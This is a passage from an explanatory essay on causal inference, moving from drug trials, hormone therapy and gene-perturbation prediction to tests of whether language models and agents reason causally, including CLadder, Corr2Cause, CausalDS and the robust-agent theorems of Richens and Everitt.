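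A larger review gives reason to suspect that it was. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs from 49 studies. Agreement was still better when researchers had copied the trial closely, with a correlation of 0.83 for those 62 pairs compared with 0.58 overall. But having to stop a regular medicine made no difference on average, and a model that included the other two explanations and the difference in the share of men accounted for only about 10% of the variation.

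The estimates in the review matched the trials on average, but only 59% were within 20% of the trial's figure. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which pooled 29 earlier reviews, also found little difference on average but large differences between individual studies. These differences matter to a doctor choosing one drug, who needs the estimate for that drug to be right.

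### Hormone therapy and heart disease

By the 1990s, several observational studies had found much less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 analysis of these studies estimated the reduction at about a third for women taking oestrogen and progestin together. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of this combination in over 16,000 women, found 29% more heart disease among those who took it.

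Confounding is one possible reason, since women who chose hormones may have been healthier to begin with. Another is that the studies made different comparisons. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* explains that the trial compared women who started the therapy with women who took a placebo, while the observational studies compared time on hormones with time off them. Women who were harmed soon after starting could therefore be missing from the observational studies.

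Suppose 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 similar women don't. In each group, 100 women have vulnerable hearts, and nobody else has a heart attack. In the first year, hormones raise a vulnerable woman's risk from 20% to 40%. After that, hormones have no effect, and her risk returns to 20%.

| | Heart attacks in year 1 | Women without one so far | Heart attacks among them in year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
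| Hormones | 40 | 960 | 12 (1.25%) |
| No hormones | 20 | 980 | 16 (1.63%) |

A study that begins in the second year and excludes women who have already had a heart attack will find 23% less risk among women on hormones, even though hormones caused 16 extra heart attacks over the two years. There is no confounding when the women start, and the second-year figures are correct, but they omit the first-year heart attacks, which matter to a woman deciding whether to start.

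In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit from hormone therapy. When they compared women who started hormones with women who didn't, as a trial would, most of the apparent protection disappeared.

The women in the trial also differed from those in the observational studies. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, notes that most of them started hormones long after the menopause, and that later analyses suggested the risks may differ for younger women. If so, Cartwright would call starting early a support factor. The review adds that oestrogen alone didn't significantly increase heart disease in the trial.

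The American regulator removed its strongest warning from hormone therapy products in November 2025. *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) reports on a long-term observational study of women aged 45 to 59, which found no increase in heart attacks, strokes, blood clots or deaths. This result fits the idea that the timing of therapy matters, but also fits a small harm hidden by the good health of women who choose hormones.

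### When adjustment works

The drug studies came much closer to the experiments than the advertising studies did, although they used far fewer variables. A likely reason is how people came to get the treatment. Of the 32 trials that RCT-DUPLICATE copied, 21 compared one active drug with another. A doctor choosing between two drugs for the same condition may have reasons that have little to do with how the patient will fare. But Facebook's auction shows ads to people partly because they are likely to respond.

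Placebo tests can help show whether an adjustment has worked, but they aren't decisive. RCT-DUPLICATE checked 35 outcomes whose expected results were roughly known in advance, and 29 came out as expected. In five of the other six cases, as with the trained men, the test failed even though the main estimate agreed well with the trial.

A trial's result can also be wrong by chance. Two trials of the same blood thinner had almost identical designs, one in patients with leg clots and the other in patients with lung clots. The hazard ratio was 0.68 in the leg trial and 1.12 in the lung trial, while RCT-DUPLICATE's estimates were 0.75 and 0.67. Wang and Schneeweiss count the lung study as a disagreement on two of their three measures, but we can't tell how much of the gap comes from errors in the claims data and how much from chance in the trial.

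These comparisons cover an unrepresentative set of questions. RCT-DUPLICATE chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders appeared in insurance claims, and required enough patients to give a precise answer. Of the 106 pairs in the 2026 review, 99 concerned drugs, and the review excluded education, policy and changes in behaviour. We can therefore infer little from it about whether adjustment would give the right answer about smaller classes or a nutrition programme. Observational estimates are also most useful where nobody can run a trial, and in those cases there is no experimental result to check them against.

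Researchers who copy a trial usually know its result in advance, but RCT-DUPLICATE also predicted the results of two trials that were still running, and both predictions agreed with what the trials found. In 16 comparisons by Hemkens and colleagues, described by Wang, Tang and colleagues, the observational study came out before the trials and tended to make treatments look much better at preventing death than the trials later did. Those studies weren't designed to copy a trial, however, so not knowing the results may not be the main reason they agreed less well.

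### Switching genes on and off

In biology, researchers can often avoid confounding by training a predictor on the results of interventions. They switch genes on or off in many thousands of cells and measure how active the other genes become. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, or about 200 million pairs, so nobody can test every combination. Researchers hope a neural network can learn from the experiments already done and predict the results of the rest.

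*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) reported that its neural network outperformed the alternatives at predicting the effects of perturbing genes that were never perturbed in its training data. The alternatives were another neural network, a model that passed effects along an estimated network of genes, and the assumption that nothing would change.

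That last alternative is easy to beat. A better one is to predict that a new intervention will have the average effect of past interventions. *Systema* (2025) tested simple averages like this on ten datasets and found that they did about as well as GEARS and two other neural networks. For example, if switching off almost any gene puts a cell under similar stress, the average will capture much of the effect of switching off a new one.

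Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven neural networks on interventions on one or two genes. Five were foundation models, which train on large general collections of data before anyone adapts them to a particular task. None of the seven beat the simple methods. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* gives the formula for one of those methods:

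predicted activity = G W Pᵀ + b

Here G contains a short list of numbers describing each measured gene, P contains a similar list for each gene that someone switches, and b is a constant. The method learns only the weights W. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple method beat the best neural networks.

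The question was still open in 2026. In July, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a simple method did at least as well as neural networks on four datasets. The task was a related one, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus already tested on others. But *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from the same year, cites recent tests in which foundation models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure according to what the predictions are for.

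An invented example shows why this matters. A biologist wants to reduce a harmful protein as much as possible by switching off one of three genes:

| Gene | True reduction | Forecast from the average | Forecast from a network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The average is off by 2.7 units on a typical gene, and the network is off by 5. But the average gives the same forecast for every gene, so it can't help the biologist choose. The network overestimates every reduction by 5 units, so a biologist comparing its forecasts would still correctly choose B.

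## Language models and agents trained by prediction

The gene networks learned from the results of interventions. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text people have written. In the longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. This looks like pure association, since the model only estimates conditional probabilities and never acts on anything while it learns.

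### Pearl on language models

Pearl once thought that learning by prediction could never get past the first level of his hierarchy. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he wrote that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at that level, however "noble or sophisticated" the property. In an interview with the statistician David Hand for *What Statisticians Want to Know about Causal Inference* (2020), he said that deep neural networks do surprisingly well at pure prediction, but that nobody can predict the effect of a policy without either causal assumptions or randomised experiments on the same intervention.

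ChatGPT made Pearl reconsider the restrictions of his causal hierarchy. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview with his co-author, he said that the restrictions no longer hold because the data are now text, which may contain information from the second and third levels. People who ran experiments wrote down what they learned, and a program can repeat it without access to the original data.

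Pearl tested ChatGPT on an example from *The Book of Why*, in which a captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and a prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. The prisoner would still have died, because the second shot would have killed him. ChatGPT first warned that it is dangerous to shoot people, but after several prompts it gave the right answer and explained it correctly. Records of real firing squads might never include a case in which only one rifleman fired, so a network trained on them would have no examples to learn the answer from. The answer can be worked out from the story, though, because the story describes the mechanism.

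Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. He expected that users would have to prompt it all over again if they asked about inoculations in a problem with the same structure. He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from its games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but in his view it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or about the combined effect of two actions.

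In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, Wu and Yu argue that GPT-4 and similar models refuted Pearl's criticism of AI. They think his structural causal models keep their theoretical value, and they still want to give artificial agents an engine for causal inference.

### Text about experiments

The hierarchy theorem still holds, but a language model's variables are words. Its training text provides first-level information about words, such as how often "recovered" follows "the patients", and the text may describe interventions in a hospital.

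Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, make this precise. They call one structural causal model "meta" with respect to another if observational data from the first can answer questions about interventions in the second. Their example starts from the fact that countries where people eat more chocolate win more Nobel Prizes per head. Suppose wealth explains the whole association. One fair coin decides whether a country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a second coin lands heads and wins many prizes if a third does, while a poor country does neither. Then:

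P(many prizes | much chocolate) = 1/2
P(many prizes | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

Figures on chocolate and prizes can't show that the second number, the overall share of countries with many prizes, is the right one for a government planning to hand out chocolate. An encyclopaedia article can, by stating that chocolate has no effect on prizes. Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem. It fits Cartwright's "no causes in, no causes out", because the article already contains a causal claim.

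Predicting a report is still different from predicting an experiment. Suppose researchers test 100 useless drugs, and five trials come out positive by chance. Journals publish all five but only ten of the other 95. A third of the published reports are positive, so a system that predicts reports well will give the next report a 33% chance of being positive, although the next trial has only a 5% chance. Authors can also be wrong. If most people who wrote about the hospital's drug had seen only the raw records, the most common claim about it would be that it raises survival from 32% to 74%, and training would reward a model for predicting that claim.

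One way to separate the two is to ask a model about experiments whose results it can't have read. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data.

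GPT-4 can't have recalled those unpublished results, but it had probably trained on reports of many similar experiments. The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can predict the effects of new interventions of a familiar kind. It is weaker evidence about a case like Bangladesh's nutrition programme, where experience elsewhere was misleading. A high correlation also doesn't rule out large errors, since forecasts that are all twice the true effect correlate perfectly with it.

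### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the causal fact was in its training data and repeating it best reduced its training error. They call such a model a causal parrot. They contrast two ways of learning that air gets colder with altitude, working it out from measurements and reading it on Wikipedia. A system that learns only by reading picks up false statements the same way as true ones, which would explain why its answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

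They say that proving the conjecture would require finding the source of the causal facts in the training text, showing that those facts were the best answers under the training objective, and showing that models give them as answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only the third.

In one test they described chains such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", with up to ten variables, and asked whether one variable caused another. GPT-3 got 45% of the answers right, and 100% after seeing worked examples. But always answering yes would have scored 75%, and the worked examples sometimes led two other models to give the same answer to every question. GPT-4 got everything right without examples, though an early version of the questions was already online when it was trained.

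A language model could answer "Does smoking cause cancer?" correctly by recalling text or by inferring the answer. We can tell these apart by asking about made-up variables. Suppose we tell a model that zory affects qixy only through a third quantity, and then remove one of the causal links. No text contains the answer, so a model that only recites should do no better than chance. A model that reasons from the stated assumptions should change its answer when we remove the link, keep it when we rename the variables, and decline to answer when we take away information it needs.

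### Corr2Cause and CLadder

Two tests from 2023 made some of these changes. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions about causal discovery. Each question lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables, rules out hidden variables, and proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph in the Markov equivalence class.

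Only one graph fits the data for the fleet of old cars, so the claim that battery and fuel have a common effect is valid. Three graphs fit the data for the insurance policy, and in one of them the arrow points from long life to healthy habits, so the claim that healthy habits directly cause a long life is invalid.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a system that always answered "invalid" would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of claims called valid that really are) with recall (the share of valid claims found):

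F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Jin's thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), reports that GPT-4 had a precision of 21% and a recall of 48% on Corr2Cause, for an F1 score of 29, while random guessing scored 20. After extra training on Corr2Cause questions, the best model scored 95. Its score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims, and to 68 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. Renaming the variables does not change the correct answers, so a model that had learned the rules of causal discovery would have scored the same.

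CLadder has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions across all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Each question comes with a short story that describes a causal graph and gives the probabilities needed for the answer. Some stories match common sense, some contradict it, and others use invented words. GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly and did about equally well on all three kinds of story. A prompt that led it step by step from the graph to the final arithmetic raised its accuracy to 70%. GPT-4 nearly always read the graph and did the arithmetic correctly, but it often misjudged the kind of causal question or derived the wrong formula.

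By 2025, companies had released reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These did much better:

| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corr2Cause, single prompt (F1) | 29 | 65 | 66 |
| Corr2Cause, four prompts in sequence (F1) | | 80 | 84 |
| CLadder (accuracy) | 62% | 92% | 92% |

The newer Corr2Cause scores come from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025), and the newer CLadder scores come from *CRAwDAD* (2025), which used a sample of 100 questions. The prompts in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* listed the steps of the PC algorithm, so its scores measure how well a model carries out a method it is given.

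### Shortcuts

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) doubt that high scores on CLadder show causal reasoning. Current reasoning models regularly score over 90%, even on newly generated CLadder questions. But a model can answer many of the questions about average effects just by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, scored 87% after training on surface features of the questions.

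Clarke and colleagues also trained four small language models on CLadder questions. All four scored between 52% and 64% before this training and over 94% after 16,000 examples, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Many copies of CLadder are online, so Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the high scores of commercial models is that these models also trained on it. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the training data are secret.

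They then deleted information that the questions depend on. Removing the causal graph and the background conditions lowered five leading models' accuracy by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities made the questions unanswerable, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero.

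The small effect of removing the graph is ambiguous, because someone who reasoned well without the graph might assume no confounding and compare the two probabilities, which usually gives CLadder's answer anyway. So the result shows that CLadder seldom requires correcting for confounding, whether or not the models could do it. The other two results are harder to reconcile with sound reasoning.

Clarke and colleagues also tested leading models on CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning, and all of them scored between 49% and 52%, no better than chance. This seems to confirm Pearl's prediction that success on one problem wouldn't carry over to another with the same structure. But the random forest scored 79% on CounterBench, so that test also has shortcuts.

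*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) raises the question of whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion at all. CLadder does not test this because it supplies the graph and the numbers.

### Newly generated problems

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) addresses several of these problems. It creates a new structural causal model for each test problem, along with a story and a table of data. The systems being tested can write and run code to analyse the data. Some questions have no answer, and a system gets credit for these only if it recognises that.

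In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the subsoil, which nobody has measured, affects both:

subsidy → irrigation → erosion
irrigation ← permeability → erosion

One question is which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. The correct answer is that the graph and the data don't determine this effect. Even with the subsidy as an instrument, determining it would require further assumptions.

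Leban and colleagues tested twelve systems. All of them recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but they differed widely in how well they judged what could be concluded from it. On an exam designed to resemble real datasets, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks marked right or wrong, and the weakest system, Gemma 4 26B, passed 59%. On a harder exam, the figures were 90% and 47%. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be determined when it couldn't, usually because of an instrumental variable. Even models that got nearly all the answerable questions right declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones.

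The systems were also overconfident in their numerical estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, mostly because the intervals were centred correctly but too narrow. A hospital that relied on such an interval could dismiss a harmful effect that the data hadn't ruled out.

These results count against the strict form of the parrot conjecture, because a program had just created the problems and nobody had written down the answers. A weaker form could still be true, in which models learned the method from textbooks and worked examples. But statistics students learn it that way too, and we don't usually call them parrots if they can apply it to new problems.

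The stories still provide the causal assumptions. A system that reasons correctly from a graph may not be able to tell whether the graph is true of a particular place, which is what Cartwright would want to know. Language models might help with that by bringing up relevant facts. For example, a model trained on anthropologists' writings might have led Bangladesh's planners to consider mothers-in-law. None of these tests measures how reliably models bring up such facts.

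### Learning to experiment from records

An agent that doesn't know what an action will do can sometimes find out by trying it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen et al., 2023) shows that a system can learn to experiment this way just by imitating records of other people's experiments.

Suppose each panel in a series has three switches, one of which turns on a lamp, and the working switch varies from panel to panel. In the records, an expert tries each switch once and then keeps using the one that worked. A system that learns to predict the expert's next move will learn to try each switch and then repeat whichever one lit the lamp. Given a new panel, it will find the right switch, even though the records don't show which one that is.

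This doesn't conflict with the hierarchy theorem, because the records contain interventions and the system learns about the new panel by intervening itself. It learned by association how to find things out. Pearl remarks that a chess program can infer nothing about a move it has never tried, but this is therefore less of a limitation for a system that has learned when to try things.

Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations in the training data were particularly helpful for learning such strategies. They expect models to develop more robust strategies if further training lets them act and see the results. They don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that confounding is no longer a problem. It was still unclear whether their findings hold in less simplified environments.

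The method also needs records of an expert who doesn't already know the answer. If somebody tells the expert which switch works, he goes straight to it, and a system that imitates him learns to choose confidently without testing anything.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of failure. In its example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert is told which box contains the prize and always opens that box. A predictor learns from records that show which box he opened and what he found, but not what he was told.

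Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that somebody opens. In the records, the expert finds a prize every time:

P(prize | a = 1) = P(prize | a = 2) = 1

The predictor makes no mistakes as long as the expert does the choosing. If the predictor has to choose instead, it will pick at random, because the expert opened each box half of the time. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it will conclude that the prize must be in box 1:

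P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1

It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and would have done the same if it had chosen box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, in which the location of the prize is a confounder.

Their remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions and everything it observes as ordinary evidence. Setting a from outside removes the arrow from θ to a, so the choice says nothing about where the prize is:

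P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The system can still learn from what it finds in the box. If o is what it finds, the two ways of updating its beliefs are:

Treating its action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ, a)
Treating its action as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|θ, a)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The second line leaves out P(a|θ), which represents how the expert would have chosen.

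Repetition makes the delusion worse. Suppose the records show experts who name the right one of two boxes 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If a predictor outputs "box 1" at random and then treats that output as an expert's statement, it will assign a 90% probability to the prize being there. Repeating the output twice more will raise the probability to 98.8% and then to 99.9%, although the predictor hasn't observed the contents of either box.

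Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then says cheeseburgers again. In ordinary text, people who say what is on a menu have usually read it, so a language model trained on such text can state what is on a menu it hasn't seen and then continue as if that statement were reliable.

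Conditioning a predictor on a good result can cause the same mistake. In the hospital, 54% of the patients who survive are resistant, compared with 25% of all patients. If we use a predictor to complete a record that ends in survival, it will produce a treatment suited to a patient who is probably resistant, even though our wanting the patient to survive is not evidence of resistance.

The problem does not arise if the system observes everything that guided the expert. A predictor that is also given the prize's location will choose and forecast correctly. Sometimes other observations provide the same information indirectly.

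Without that information, the remedy depends on knowing the causal order. If somebody puts the prize in whichever box the player has chosen, the choice determines where the prize is, and the predictor is correct to place it in the chosen box. The records would look the same whether the prize was placed before or after the choice. Ortega and colleagues also show how to train a system to treat its actions as interventions. The system acts for itself, and the trainer corrects it with what the expert would have done in its place.

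### What robust agents must have learned

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent performs well under many interventions on its environment, we can use its decisions alone to work out a causal model of the variables that affect its payoff, and so infer something about what it has learned. The agent is told about each intervention and can adjust its decision. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how far the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. The model is approximate if regret stays low under all the interventions, and exact if regret is zero.

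The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its payoff.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The changes include interventions on each relevant variable and random mixtures of such interventions.

It also allows for exceptions, but these have measure zero, like the exceptions to the hierarchy theorem.

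A bet on the weather shows how the proof works. An agent wins £1 if it correctly says whether it will rain. Low air pressure brings rain 80% of the time, but we don't know this figure and want to find it from the agent's bets. We tell the agent that with probability q we will force the day to be dry, and otherwise we will force the pressure to be low. The chance of rain is then 0.8(1 − q), so an agent with no regret will stop betting on rain when this falls to one half:

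0.8(1 − q) = 0.5, so q = 0.375

If we see the agent switch at 0.375, we can calculate the original figure as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If we allow the agent up to 5p of regret, it might switch when the chance of rain is anywhere between 47.5% and 52.5%. We would then estimate the figure as between 76% and 84%.

If we push the barometer's needle up or down, a good agent's bets on rain won't change, so we can infer from them that the needle has no effect on rain. An agent that had learned only the association would bet on rain whenever we pushed the needle down, and it would often lose. Because we can infer causal facts from a robust agent's bets, the hierarchy theorem implies that observational data can't be enough to train one unless causal assumptions come from somewhere else.

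In 2025 Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in a single environment (*General Agents Contain World Models*). The theorem applies when the agent can see the complete state of the environment and achieves long sequences of goals almost as reliably as possible. The agent's choices then reveal approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

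Suppose a robot has a button that works 80% of the time. We let it choose between two goals: that the button works at most k times in 100 presses, or that it works more than k times. A capable robot will switch from the second goal to the first when k rises past about 80, so we can estimate the button's success rate from the robot's choices. Longer sequences of presses give more accurate estimates. An agent that only pursues goals one step ahead need not contain a model of this success rate.

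The probabilities in the 2025 theorem are second-level facts about the agent's own actions. They don't include a causal graph of the environment, so they don't show what would happen if someone changed a variable the agent can't control.

Both theorems apply only to agents that perform well across a very wide range of changes or goals, and nobody can test a system on all of them. The theorems therefore don't show that GPT-6 Astra or any other trained system has a causal model. A high score on 100 or 200 tasks is some evidence that a system would do well on similar ones, but it doesn't establish a limit on regret for interventions that the tasks left out.

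The theorems also don't show how an agent stores its knowledge. An outside observer can calculate the causal model from the agent's decisions, but the agent may be unable to use that model for anything else. A huge table listing the best bet for every possible change in the weather would satisfy the conditions of the 2024 theorem, even if no part of it looked like a causal graph.

The causal model covers only the variables that somebody varied. Suppose a system gave good advice at the first hospital no matter how many patients were resistant, but nobody had ever changed the patients' diet. The system could still misread the high blood pressure at the second hospital and recommend the drug to patients whom the drug would kill.
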